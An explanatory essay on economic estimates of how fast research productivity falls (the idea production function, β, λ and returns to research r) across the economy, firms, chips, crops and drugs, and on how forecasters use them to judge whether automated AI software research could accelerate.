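# Economic estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find, and their use in forecasting AI software progress

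## What does it mean that ideas get harder to find, and why does it matter for AI?

In economics, the claim that ideas are getting harder to find means a field needs more and more research to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Computer chips are the standard example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s onward. But in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found falling returns to research across a wide range of industries, products and firms.

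The claim that ideas get harder to find matters for AI because AI companies increasingly use AI systems to write the code and run the experiments behind the next AI systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces this practice from early optimisation tools to current research agents. Better software lets the same chips do more research, and more research produces better software. This loop speeds up if the supply of AI research grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement, and otherwise slows down. Economists had already fitted an equation for that difficulty to decades of data, and people who forecast AI progress borrowed both the equation and the resulting estimates.

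### Ideas and research productivity

Growth economists use the word "idea" in a narrow sense. In the working-paper version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define ideas as proportional improvements, so that a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth. A seed variety that raises a harvest from 100 to 110 bushels per acre counts for as much as one that raises it from 200 to 220. They admit that this definition is convenient, and that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

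Whether ideas are getting harder to find in a field can depend on how ideas are defined. An OECD essay uses American corn as an example. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Measured in bushels, research was about as productive at the end as at the start. But yields rose from near 100 bushels per acre to near 150, so annual growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0%. On the proportional definition, the same amount of research was producing a third fewer ideas per year by the end.

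Bloom and his co-authors measure research effort, written S, as an "effective number of researchers", which is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. A laboratory that spends $20 million a year when such workers earn $100,000 has an effort of 200, whether the money goes to salaries or microscopes. Less talented recruits earn less and so add less to the total.

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. If a laboratory's 200 effective researchers improve a product by 2% a year, each contributes 0.01 percentage points. If it later needs 400 for the same 2%, research productivity has halved. Many growth models assume that research productivity stays constant, which would let a fixed number of researchers sustain exponential growth indefinitely. Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption and rejected it based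 on their data.

### The idea production function

A more flexible equation allows research productivity to fall. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, builds his account of long-run growth on it:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · S^λ

This is the idea production function. A is the level of the technology (yield per acre, transistors per chip, output per worker), S is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponents β and λ describe two different ways that returns to research can diminish.

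The exponent β measures "fishing out": researchers find the easiest ideas first, as anglers catch the easiest fish, so later ideas take more effort. When A doubles and effort stays the same, A's growth rate is multiplied by 2^(−β). If β = 0, the growth rate doesn't change. If β = 1, it halves, so a constant research team adds a constant absolute amount each year, as in the OECD essay's account of corn. If β is above 1, even the absolute gains shrink. Some authors use φ = 1 − β instead, so a negative φ means that absolute gains shrink.

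The exponent λ measures "stepping on toes", the duplication that occurs when researchers work at the same time, much as two proofreaders given the same page will mark many of the same errors. If λ = 1, doubling the research effort doubles the rate of progress; if λ = 3/4, it raises the rate by only about 68%. Spreading the work over more years reduces this duplication but doesn't affect fishing out, which depends on how far the technology has already advanced.

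Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 as their benchmark for three reasons. Their wage adjustment already gives less weight to less talented recruits, they expect less duplication when research expands gradually than when it doubles within a year, and economists have not agreed on any other value. When they reran their estimates with λ = 3/4, research productivity fell more slowly but still fell in nearly every case.

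### Returns to research effort

Suppose that a technology grows at a steady percentage rate for a long time. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, and the drag from a rising A must exactly cancel the push from a rising S. In growth rates, β times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of S. Rearranging gives:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) · growth rate of S

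The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times the technology doubles in the long run each time research effort doubles. With r = 0.5, effort has to double twice for the technology to double once. With r = 2, doubling effort once doubles the technology twice, a fourfold improvement.

A record of steady growth can be used to estimate the ratio r = λ/β, but not the two exponents separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a forecast of how AI research could speed up technological progress, uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, which makes r about 0.31. Using λ = 1 and β = 3.2 would give the same r and fit steady growth equally well.

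"In the long run" needs some care, because doubling a workforce overnight does not double a technology that rests on all the work done before. Jones makes the dependence explicit by solving the equation for any history of research:

A^β = A₀^β + β · K

Here A₀ is the starting level and K is cumulative research, the sum over time of S^λ. Once K is large enough that A₀ matters little, A rises in proportion to K^(1/β). *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore words the definition of r slightly differently, as the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative input. Under that paper's definition of input, 200 people working for a year supply twice as much as 100 people in the same time.

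Growth can also take a very long time to settle at its long-run rate. Jones considers an economy whose productivity growth is falling from 2% a year towards a steady 1%. Growth gets halfway there in 14 years if β = 3, but takes 203 years if β = 0.2. A field with mild fishing out can therefore spend its whole recorded history away from the steady state that the simple formula for r assumes.

### When the technology supplies the research

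Economists usually assume that research effort grows for reasons outside their models, because populations grow, more people go to university, and governments and firms spend more on laboratories. AI could change that by supplying the research effort itself.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, and let A stand for how much research labour they supply per unit of compute. Ord gives the short derivation. Research labour is the stock of compute, C, multiplied by efficiency, so S = C · A. A better algorithm, once found, can run on every chip at the same time, and a doubling of A therefore doubles the entire research force. Putting C · A in place of S gives:

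growth rate of A = θ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If C is fixed and λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, each improvement lowers the growth rate. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. The feedback threshold is therefore r = λ/β = 1. (Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, which also exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.) Holding compute fixed leaves out any help from new chips. Treating research as pure labour also leaves out the compute that experiments use, which is why *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models effort as a mixture of labour and compute.

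Human history is a rough precedent for a loop above the threshold. More people could farm more land and also think of better ways to farm it, so food supply more than kept pace with population. Davidson and colleagues note that world population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

Growth after the loop closes depends heavily on β. If λ = 1, then r is 1/β and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−β). We assume the first doubling takes a year.

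| β | r | Growth rate after A doubles | First four doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.23 times the old rate | 1 year, 4.3 years, 18 years, 79 years |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.15 times the old rate | 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months, 7.9 months |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.74 times the old rate | 12 months, 6.9 months, 4.0 months, 2.3 months |

The top row is close to published estimates for the whole American economy, and the bottom row is close to those for computer chips. The middle row is close to r = 1.2, a figure for AI software that Davidson and colleagues cite, although its range is wide, from 0.4 to 3.6.

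With β = 3.1, the loop adds almost nothing after the first turn or two. With β = 0.8, progress accelerates, but so gently that an observer might need several doublings to be sure of it. In the last two rows, the doubling times shrink so regularly that, taken literally, infinitely many of them fit into less than eight years for β = 0.8 and less than two and a half years for β = 0.2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Efficiency would reach some limit first, or the time needed to go once around the loop would stop shrinking, and the equation would stop describing events well before the date at which it reaches infinity. The threshold r = 1 therefore separates progress that speeds up for a while from progress that slows down from the outset.

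Falling research productivity is compatible with either outcome. Research productivity falls as the technology improves whenever β is above zero, but acceleration requires only that β be smaller than λ. In the middle row of the table, each doubling of A cuts research productivity to 57% of its former level but also doubles the number of AI researchers, so the growth rate rises to 115% of its old level. Corn would be the borderline case on the OECD essay's figures, because constant effort brought constant absolute gains. If corn could do its own plant breeding, and λ were 1, yields would grow exponentially at a constant rate.

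Research productivity can fall steeply even when β is small. Bloom and colleagues point out that it fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, at about 7% a year against 5%. But chip density was growing by 35% a year and the economy's productivity by only about 1.5%. Dividing each decline by the growth that accompanied it gives a β of 0.2 for chips and more than 3 for the economy. Chip research became less productive so quickly because the industry put so much effort into it and increased chip density so much.

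### Why forecasters looked to other fields

Finding out which side of the threshold AI software is on would take long series of measurements of both software efficiency and the research effort behind it, and hardly any exist. The research organisation Epoch AI found detailed records for one program, an open-source chess engine. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* relies on only a single average rate of improvement, compared with counts of publishing authors.

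An estimate from so little evidence depends heavily on its prior, the range of values a forecaster thinks likely before considering the direct evidence. An estate agent valuing a flat, for example, starts from what others on the street have sold for and revises that guess after a visit. The less the agent learns from the visit, the more the valuation depends on the starting guess. Epoch AI began with a deliberately vague prior for r and updated it on one data point per field, which left wide ranges that extended both above and below 1.

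Newer estimates are still uncertain. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates the returns to research on AI software efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also notes that existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of about ten.

The economists' measurements appealed to forecasters because they covered decades and came from the same equation, and because r has no units, so a value for wheat can be compared directly with one for chips. But the estimates differ too much to supply a single starting guess. The economy-wide figure of 0.32 would make a self-sustaining acceleration in AI software look improbable, while the figure of 5 for chips would make it look almost certain. A forecaster who uses these estimates therefore also has to judge which field AI software most resembles.

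## What do the estimates for the whole economy and for firms show?

The growth models that economists built around 1990 treated research productivity as constant, so doubling a country's researchers would double its growth rate. Paul Romer, whose 1990 model became a classic example, considered whether research opportunities might be diminishing and saw no evidence of it in recent history. In 1995, Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* pointed out that research effort in the United States had risen many times over while the growth rate had stayed flat. Later estimates quantified this mismatch.

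### From research spending to a value of β

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in the American economy by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. They average it over each decade from the 1930s onward. To measure research effort, they divide the national accounts' figure for investment in "intellectual property products" by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This investment is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films.

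By this measure, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. If research productivity had stayed constant, that increase would have raised a growth rate of 1.5% to about 35%. Instead, TFP growth fell by a little under half, which means research productivity fell 41-fold, or about 5.1% a year. At that pace it halves roughly every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

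Dividing the 5.1% annual decline by TFP growth of about 1.5% a year gives a β of 3.4, the value in the 2017 working paper. Bloom and colleagues revised β to about 3.1 in the 2020 journal version. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) converts this into returns to research effort of r ≈ 0.32. At that value, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%, and doubling productivity takes between eight and nine times as much research effort.

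Most of this result comes from the growth of research effort. Of the 5.1% annual decline in research productivity, 4.3 points reflect rising effort and only 0.8 reflect slower TFP growth. An error in measuring effort would therefore carry over almost directly into β, but only a very large one would bring r up to the feedback threshold of 1. On the working paper's figures, r would reach 1 only if effective research had grown by about 0.7% a year since the 1930s, a total rise of about two-thirds instead of 23-fold.

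The assumption about duplicated work matters much less. With λ = 3/4, Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell by 4.1% a year. Dividing by the same 1.5% gives β ≈ 2.7 and r ≈ 0.27, compared with 0.29 for λ = 1 on the same data. The ratio r = λ/β barely changes because β falls along with λ.

The decline was also uneven. Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s. Measured from the 1980s, the halving time is about 26 years, twice the 13-year average over most of a century. Research productivity rose slightly from the 1980s to the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered.

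### Fitting the equation to yearly data

Bloom and colleagues compare research productivity in decades far apart, which makes little use of the years between. Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI used the same dataset's yearly figures from 1948 to 2014. Over that period, TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. Under the steady-growth formula, dividing TFP growth by the growth in research effort gives r ≈ 0.27.

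Erdil and colleagues also fitted the whole equation. Actual productivity sometimes falls, as American TFP did between 1976 and 1983, but the idea production function does not allow a fall while anyone is doing research. They therefore added random shocks to the equation. They then estimated β and λ by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed history most probable. Unlike Bloom and colleagues, they did not fix λ at 1. Their best fit has β = 5.42 and λ = 1.33, so r = 0.245.

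To see how much chance could have affected this result, they repeated the fit 100 times using bootstrapping, a resampling method. Six fits gave a negative λ, which would mean that extra research slows progress. Among the rest, the median r was 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056. The original estimate of 0.32 is just over one standard error higher, so the two are compatible, but they imply noticeably different research requirements. At r = 0.25, doubling productivity takes 16 times as much research.

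The separate estimates of β and λ are much less certain than the estimate of their ratio. The standard error is about 2.5 for β and 0.8 for λ, because research effort and TFP both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 yearly observations provide only about as much information for telling β and λ apart as three would.

The same smoothness causes a more serious problem, which is that the data cannot rule out λ = 0, meaning that measured research had no effect on TFP. Erdil and colleagues tested this and found a p-value of 0.13, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They conclude that anyone who believes that growth in the number of researchers drove American productivity must have reasons independent of these data.

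Anyone who accepts that research raises productivity, as most people do, can still use the estimate of r. But the test also means that the yearly data give little help in choosing between measures of research effort. A measure that rose just as smoothly at half the speed might fit about as well, and it would roughly double r. The estimates of 0.25 and 0.32 are therefore reliable only if intellectual property investment divided by graduate wages is a good measure of research effort. Their agreement is not evidence that it is, because both estimates use that measure.

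### Research inside firms

A figure for the whole economy can also mislead because the number of products can grow. Suppose an economy has ten products, each with 100 researchers who improve it by 2% a year. Later it has 20 products, each still with 100 researchers and 2% annual improvement. Total research has doubled and growth has not changed, so research productivity appears to have halved, although no product has become harder to improve. In the late 1990s, several economists built growth models on this idea to reconcile constant research productivity with the national data.

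If they were right, research effort should stay roughly constant within each product line. Bloom and colleagues looked for this pattern in specific technologies, such as chips and crops, and in Compustat, a database of public companies' accounts. They started with 15,128 American firms that had reported research spending since 1980. They divided that spending by skilled wages, as before, and measured output in four ways: sales, stock market value, number of employees and sales per employee.

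None of these measures counts ideas directly. Bloom and colleagues justify them partly by citing earlier findings that a firm's market value jumps on news that it has won a patent, and that firms with more patents later grow faster in sales and employment. In many economic models, too, a firm expands when it becomes more productive.

They averaged each firm's growth over the 1980s, the 1990s, 2000–2007 and 2010–2015, leaving out the financial crisis. To be included, a firm needed at least three yearly growth figures in a decade and data for two decades in a row. They also dropped any decade in which a firm's output shrank, reasoning that the decline was clearly not the result of innovation. The table gives their results for firms they could follow over three decades, with r calculated as 1/β.

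| Measure of output | Firms | Growth of research effort per year | Change in research productivity per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 469 | 6.7% | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Stock market value | 335 | 5.6% | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Employees | 319 | 6.9% | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Sales per employee | 337 | 2.4% | −4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

For the 149 firms with sales data in all four periods, research effort rose almost 14-fold while research productivity fell 40-fold. Individual firms varied widely. Of the 469 firms in the first row, about 12% became more productive at research, and only about 4% had roughly constant research productivity, meaning it changed by less than 1% a year in either direction.

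This is good evidence against the idea that research productivity falls only because the economy keeps adding firms. It is weaker evidence against the same idea about products, because a growing company can also add product lines.

### Why β is smaller for firms

When Bloom and colleagues measured firms' output by sales, research productivity fell about twice as fast within firms as in the whole economy, but β was only about a third as large. As with chips, β was smaller because output grew faster. The figures in the table imply that sales in the sample grew by about 10% a year, while TFP in the economy grew by about 1.5%.

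Sales can grow for reasons other than better technology, such as building another factory, buying a competitor or winning customers with advertising. When one supermarket chain takes shoppers from another, its sales rise, but the two chains' combined sales do not. Firms also benefit from research they did not pay for, at universities or suppliers. Crediting all of this growth to a firm's own research makes β look smaller than it is.

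The selection rules probably also lower the estimate of β, because they keep firms that were growing. Bloom and colleagues checked whether excluding shrinking firms caused the fall in research productivity. When they included those firms and counted any growth below 1% as 1%, research productivity still fell by 10.3% a year among 986 firms. This check supports the decline but not the value of β, because adding slow-growing firms lowers average output growth, and dividing a similar decline by slower growth gives a larger β.

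Even if better technology were the only source of a firm's growth, β would depend on what was measured. Suppose that every 1% gain in productivity lets a firm cut its prices and win 3% more sales. Sales are then proportional to the cube of productivity, so a β of 3.3 for productivity becomes 1.1 for sales. More generally, if X = A^k, then β is k times smaller for X than for A, and r is k times larger. The ratio r has no units, but its value depends on which quantity is treated as the technology, so the same laboratory could be below the threshold by one measure and above it by another.

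Sales per employee looks closer to productivity, but it may not rise when a firm's technology improves. In simple models of competition for workers, a more productive firm hires until its sales per employee match those of other firms, so better technology makes the firm larger instead.

The estimate of β could also be too large, because companies often grow quickly when young and slow down later for reasons unrelated to their research. In the sales sample, about 4.4 percentage points of the 11.1% annual decline in research productivity came from slower sales growth, and the rest came from rising research effort. If the whole slowdown in sales growth were due to firms maturing, β would be about 0.7 and r about 1.5.

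The firm data therefore show that falling research productivity is widespread, but they are not enough to determine whether r is above or below 1. The economy-wide estimate is closer to a measure of technological progress, and errors would have to be much larger to raise it to 1.

### What a low r implies for future growth

If r is about a third, it is not obvious how American income per person could have grown by around 2% a year for 150 years. Jones addresses this with a theory called semi-endogenous growth. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas. Researchers produce the ideas, and in the long run their number can grow only as fast as the population. Long-run growth in income per person therefore equals population growth multiplied by a constant, which is r if TFP is the measure of technology. With r at a third and the population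 growing by 1% a year, income per person would grow by only about 0.3% a year and take about 200 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2% growth.

Jones's explanation is that most past growth came from changes that cannot continue forever. He estimates that rising population accounts for only about 20% of American growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, better use of existing workers and capital, and a rising share of the world's people working in research. That share cannot exceed 100%, and education has a limit too. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive and everyone stops after 20 years, schooling no longer makes each generation of researchers more productive than the last.

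Once these sources run out, growth should slow towards the rate that population growth can support, and that rate would fall if populations stopped growing or shrank. With β near 3, the slowdown would take decades rather than centuries. But Jones does not treat the slowdown as inevitable. Many talented people in China and India, and many talented women around the world, never had the chance to become inventors, and bringing them into research could support growth for a long time. He also considers the possibility that AI could replace human researchers, in which case population would no longer limit growth.

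A low r would not then guarantee slow growth. Erdil and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which capital, such as machines, supplies the research effort:

output = A · K^α

Here K is the stock of capital, and the economy invests a constant share of its output in new capital. Doubling K directly raises output by α doublings. It also doubles research effort, which eventually adds another r doublings through A. If r + α is greater than 1, output more than doubles, so the economy can build capital faster than before and growth accelerates.

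The requirement that r exceed 1 applies to AI software improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI notes that acceleration is considerably easier when hardware and software advance together. In the model with capital, an r of 0.32 is enough if α is above 0.68, and an r of 0.25 is enough if α is above 0.75. Economists usually put α at about a third for today's economy, far below both thresholds. But if machines could do nearly all the work that people now do, α would approach 1, and even the lowest of these estimates of r would be enough for growth to accelerate.

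## What do chips, crops and medicine show?

Figures for the whole economy and for firms combine many kinds of progress, so Bloom and colleagues also studied single technologies, comparing progress in one product with the research that went into it. This requires decades of records on both, which few fields have. In a March 2018 talk, they said they had considered aircraft speed, lighting, solar panels and genome sequencing, among other cases, but dropped them because they could not measure the research input. They kept computer chips, four American crops, new drugs, cancer and heart disease.

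These fields were chosen for their data, so they may not represent technology in general. The values of β for chips and crops differ widely. The returns to research effort, r, are about 5 for chips and mostly between 0.14 and 0.4 for crops.

### Computer chips

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in chips by Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors per chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35% a year. They treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014, so every change in research productivity comes from a change in research effort.

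Research effort was harder to measure. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, describe collecting data on the research spending of more than 35 companies. Many of these companies, such as IBM and Toshiba, also did research on other things, so the appendix uses patents to estimate how much of their spending went to chips. If a tenth of a conglomerate's patents concern semiconductors, a tenth of its research budget counts as chip research. The researchers took particular care over the early 1970s, because leaving out companies that have since disappeared would overstate the later growth in effort.

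Research effort rose 18-fold over the 43 years, or 6.8% a year. It doubled about four times while chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. This gives an r of 5 and a β of 0.2.

Some readers thought "harder to find" was an odd description of this record. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the study, counted 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which would make chips about 32 million times as dense. It asked why anyone should be surprised that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as the first. Those figures imply an r of about 5.4. The disagreement is over wording, because chip research became much less productive per researcher but also had unusually mild diminishing returns.

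The value of r depends on which companies' research is counted. The narrowest count scales every company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, and gives only an eightfold rise in effort and an r of about 7. A broader count scales down only the conglomerates' budgets and includes specialist chipmakers' in full, which gives a 26-fold rise and an r of about 4.6. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise and an r of 2.6, but Intel was three years old in 1971, so most of that rise reflects its growth from a start-up into one of the world's largest companies. This count also leaves out other firms that were working on denser chips.

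A different problem, raised in a reanalysis on the blog Nintil, is that Intel's budget is far larger than the others in the data and that the list mixes chip designers with chip manufacturers. Because packing transistors more tightly is mainly a manufacturing achievement, Nintil kept only TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, and the suppliers of chip-making equipment. Their spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about eightfold after dividing by the wages of skilled workers.

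Nintil's count of effort rose eightfold in 20 years, while the narrowest count took 43 years to rise as much. Nintil concluded that the original result stands because both counts rose eightfold, but that comparison ignores the difference in time. At one doubling every two years, density doubled ten times in Nintil's 20 years while effort doubled three times, which gives an r of about 3.3. TSMC was still a young company in 1995, so some of the rise in effort may again reflect a firm growing into its industry.

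The appendix also covers productivity (TFP) in the American semiconductor industry from 1975 to 2011. Progress on this measure is slower, at roughly 15% a year. Bloom and colleagues compare it with research done five years earlier to allow for the delay between laboratory and factory. On the broad count of research, β is about 0.4 and r is about 2.5.

All these estimates put r for chips well above the feedback threshold of 1. For r to be as low as 1 on the density measure, research effort would have had to grow as fast as density did, about three-million-fold since 1971, and gaps in the spending records could not plausibly account for that much growth.

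### Crops

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat by the average harvest per acre on American farms. They prefer this measure to output per farmer, which also rises when farmers buy bigger tractors. They smooth the yearly figures because a drought or a pest can cut a harvest far more than good weather can raise it. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015.

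"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort on crops in two ways. The first counts only research that makes the plants themselves more productive: cross-breeding, genetic modification, better nutrient uptake, and resistance to insects and herbicides. The second adds research on crop protection, meaning better herbicides and pesticides. Both include public and private spending.

| Crop, 1969–2009 | Rise in effort, seeds only | Rise in effort, with crop protection | Yield growth in 2009 relative to 1969 |
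|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | 5.3-fold | 0.4 times |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | 7.3-fold | 1.3 times |
| Cotton | 11-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8 times |
| Wheat | 6-fold | 2-fold | 0.5 times |

The last column follows from dividing the rise in effort by the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues report.

The two measures of effort differ so much because seed research was small in 1969 and grew quickly, while research on crop protection was already large and grew slowly, if at all. A 23-fold rise in seed research therefore raised the combined total by a much smaller factor. As a rough check, if spending on protecting each crop did not shrink, seed research made up at most about a fifth of the combined total for corn in 1969, and at most about 7% for cotton.

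β depends on which research is counted. With seed research alone, it is 7.2 for corn, 6.3 for soybeans and 6.8 for wheat. Adding crop protection lowers these to 4.5, 3.8 and 3.7. The wider measure matches yields better, because reducing losses to weeds and insects increases the harvest whatever seed the farmer planted. But it is less reliable. Bloom and colleagues had no direct figures for how companies divided crop-protection research among crops, so they estimated the shares by averaging three related measures. Even for seeds, they had each crop's share of private research for only eight years between 1960 and 2001 and used linear interpolation for the years between.

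Cotton behaved differently from the other crops. Its yields were growing nearly three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. If only seed research is counted, research effort rose by an even larger factor, so research productivity fell and β is 2.5. If crop protection research is also counted, effort rose only 1.7-fold, so research productivity increased by 1.3% a year and β is −0.9.

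The negative β for cotton should be read cautiously, because 40 years of one crop is a short record and a few good or bad years near either end can change the estimate. Taken literally, it means that each improvement in cotton made the next one easier. The steady-growth formula for r, which divides the average growth of yields by the growth of effort, gives about 1 for cotton on the same data. For wheat, it gives about 0.5, while 1/β gives 0.27. The crop estimates support the view that r is low, but they are not accurate to the decimal places reported.

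Estimates for corn depend heavily on which research is counted as effort. The OECD essay compares corn yields with research across all of American agriculture, and its figures correspond to a β of 1 and an r of 1. Bloom and colleagues count only research aimed at corn, which grew by 4% to 8% a year, and get an r between 0.14 and 0.22. The essay's measure includes much work on livestock and other crops, while the narrower measures omit general biology that corn breeders could use, so neither approach establishes how hard corn was to improve. Still, none of the estimates of r is above 1.

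Agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, also object that the study divides growth in one period by the number of researchers in the same period. In agriculture, they argue, research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many later years and can depreciate. For example, insects can evolve to overcome a plant's resistance, and breeders must then work just to maintain yields.

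A delay between research and its results biases the estimate of β upward when a field has recently expanded. Much of the research that seed companies were doing in the 2000s could not yet have reached farms by 2009, so counting it in full makes research look less productive than it was. If effort had grown at a constant rate, the delay alone would not bias β, because effort 20 years ago would have grown at the same rate as effort today. Depreciation also pushes the estimate up, because some of the effort went into preventing losses, and yield figures don't count the losses that were prevented.

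### The estimates side by side

The table lists the values for chips and agriculture, with the economy-wide estimate for comparison. All of them are based on the assumption that λ = 1, so r = 1/β.

| Technology | Research counted | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, TFP | Intellectual property investment | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
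| Chip density | Main count | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Chip density | Narrowest count | 1971–2014 | −4.8% | 0.14 | 7 |
| Chip density | Intel only | 1971–2014 | −13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Semiconductor industry, TFP | Broad count | 1975–2011 | −5.6% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Agriculture, TFP | United States | 1970–2007 | −3.7% | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Agriculture, TFP | Worldwide | 1980–2010 | −5.5% | 3.3 | 0.30 |
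| Corn yield | Seeds only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn yield | With crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Soybean yield | Seeds only | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Soybean yield | With crop protection | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Cotton yield | Seeds only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Cotton yield | With crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 | none |
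| Wheat yield | Seeds only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Wheat yield | With crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |

The appendix gives β for the three sector-wide TFP rows only under alternative wage adjustments. The values here are approximate, with an adjustment of one percentage point a year removed.

Each estimate of β comes from comparing research productivity at two dates with the progress made in between. Erdil and colleagues advise against this shortcut because it is prone to error, and recommend fitting the whole equation where the data allow it. But they find that the shortcut gives good results in the cases where Bloom and colleagues used it. The data are a larger source of uncertainty than the shortcut.

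Errors in measuring research effort distort the estimates far more in slow-growing fields. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, in which case the price of a given amount of talent has risen faster than wages, and research effort has grown more slowly than measured. Bloom and colleagues tested this by adding 1% a year to wage growth. Research productivity then falls one percentage point a year more slowly in every field. This lowers β by one point divided by the field's growth rate, which is only 0.03 for chips (35% growth) but 1.1 for wheat (about 0.9% growth). For wheat, that raises r from 0.27 to 0.38 on the measure that includes crop protection. The differences among crops therefore deserve little weight.

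American agriculture as a whole has an r of about 0.45, higher than nearly all the single-crop estimates. TFP includes savings in labour, land and machinery as well as larger harvests, and it covers livestock. Using it also means researchers don't have to divide research budgets among crops. For a forecaster who wants one number for farming, the sector-wide estimates are probably better than the average β of 4.8 that Bloom and colleagues gave for seeds in their 2018 talk, which implies an r of 0.21.

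The economy's r of 0.32 is much closer to the estimates for farming than to those for chips. One possible reason is that slow-improving sectors limit growth in the whole economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers an economy that accumulates several inputs to production, each with its own r. If the economy needs those inputs in fixed proportions, the one with the lowest r largely determines how fast output can grow.

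### Why chip research became less productive so quickly

Chips have by far the smaller β, but research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole because research effort rose faster. When growth is constant, an 18-fold rise in effort is by definition an 18-fold fall in research productivity. β determines how much progress the extra effort produced.

Corn is a good comparison for chips because research effort grew by a similar amount in both fields. Over about four decades, it rose 23-fold for corn seeds and 18-fold for chips. In that time corn yields rose by roughly three-quarters, while chip density rose about three-million-fold. Despite that difference, research productivity fell steeply in both fields.

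Bloom and colleagues suggest that the industry expanded its research so quickly because chips are useful almost everywhere. Demand for better chips grew fast enough to make the spending worthwhile even as each doubling cost more than the last. A low β helps too, since a company gets more improvement for each increase in its research budget.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also says that chip research grew faster than research in any other part of the economy, but the paper's own figures do not quite support this. Chip research grew by 6.8% a year, compared with nearly 8% for corn and soybean seeds and 7% to 9% for clinical trials in cancer and heart disease. It did grow considerably faster than research in the economy as a whole, which grew by 4.3% a year, and that difference is enough to explain why research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy.

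Ranked by how fast research productivity fell, chips look worse than wheat with crop protection included. Ranked by β, they are far better.

### New drugs

Medicine has no natural equivalent of transistors per chip. For drugs, Bloom and colleagues count the new molecular entities that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. New molecular entities, such as the cancer drug Taxol, are medicines that are not versions of an existing one. To measure research effort, they take the industry's spending from an annual survey and divide it, as usual, by skilled wages.

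Between 1970 and 2015, research effort rose by 6.0% a year, or nearly 15-fold. (The appendix gives ninefold in one place, which does not fit that growth rate over the full period.) Drug approvals per effective researcher fell by 3.5% a year, or about fivefold.

Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, about 6.5% a year, and then partly recovered, with some of the highest numbers of approvals on record in 2014 and 2015. Ending the series in 2007 would have nearly doubled the measured rate of decline.

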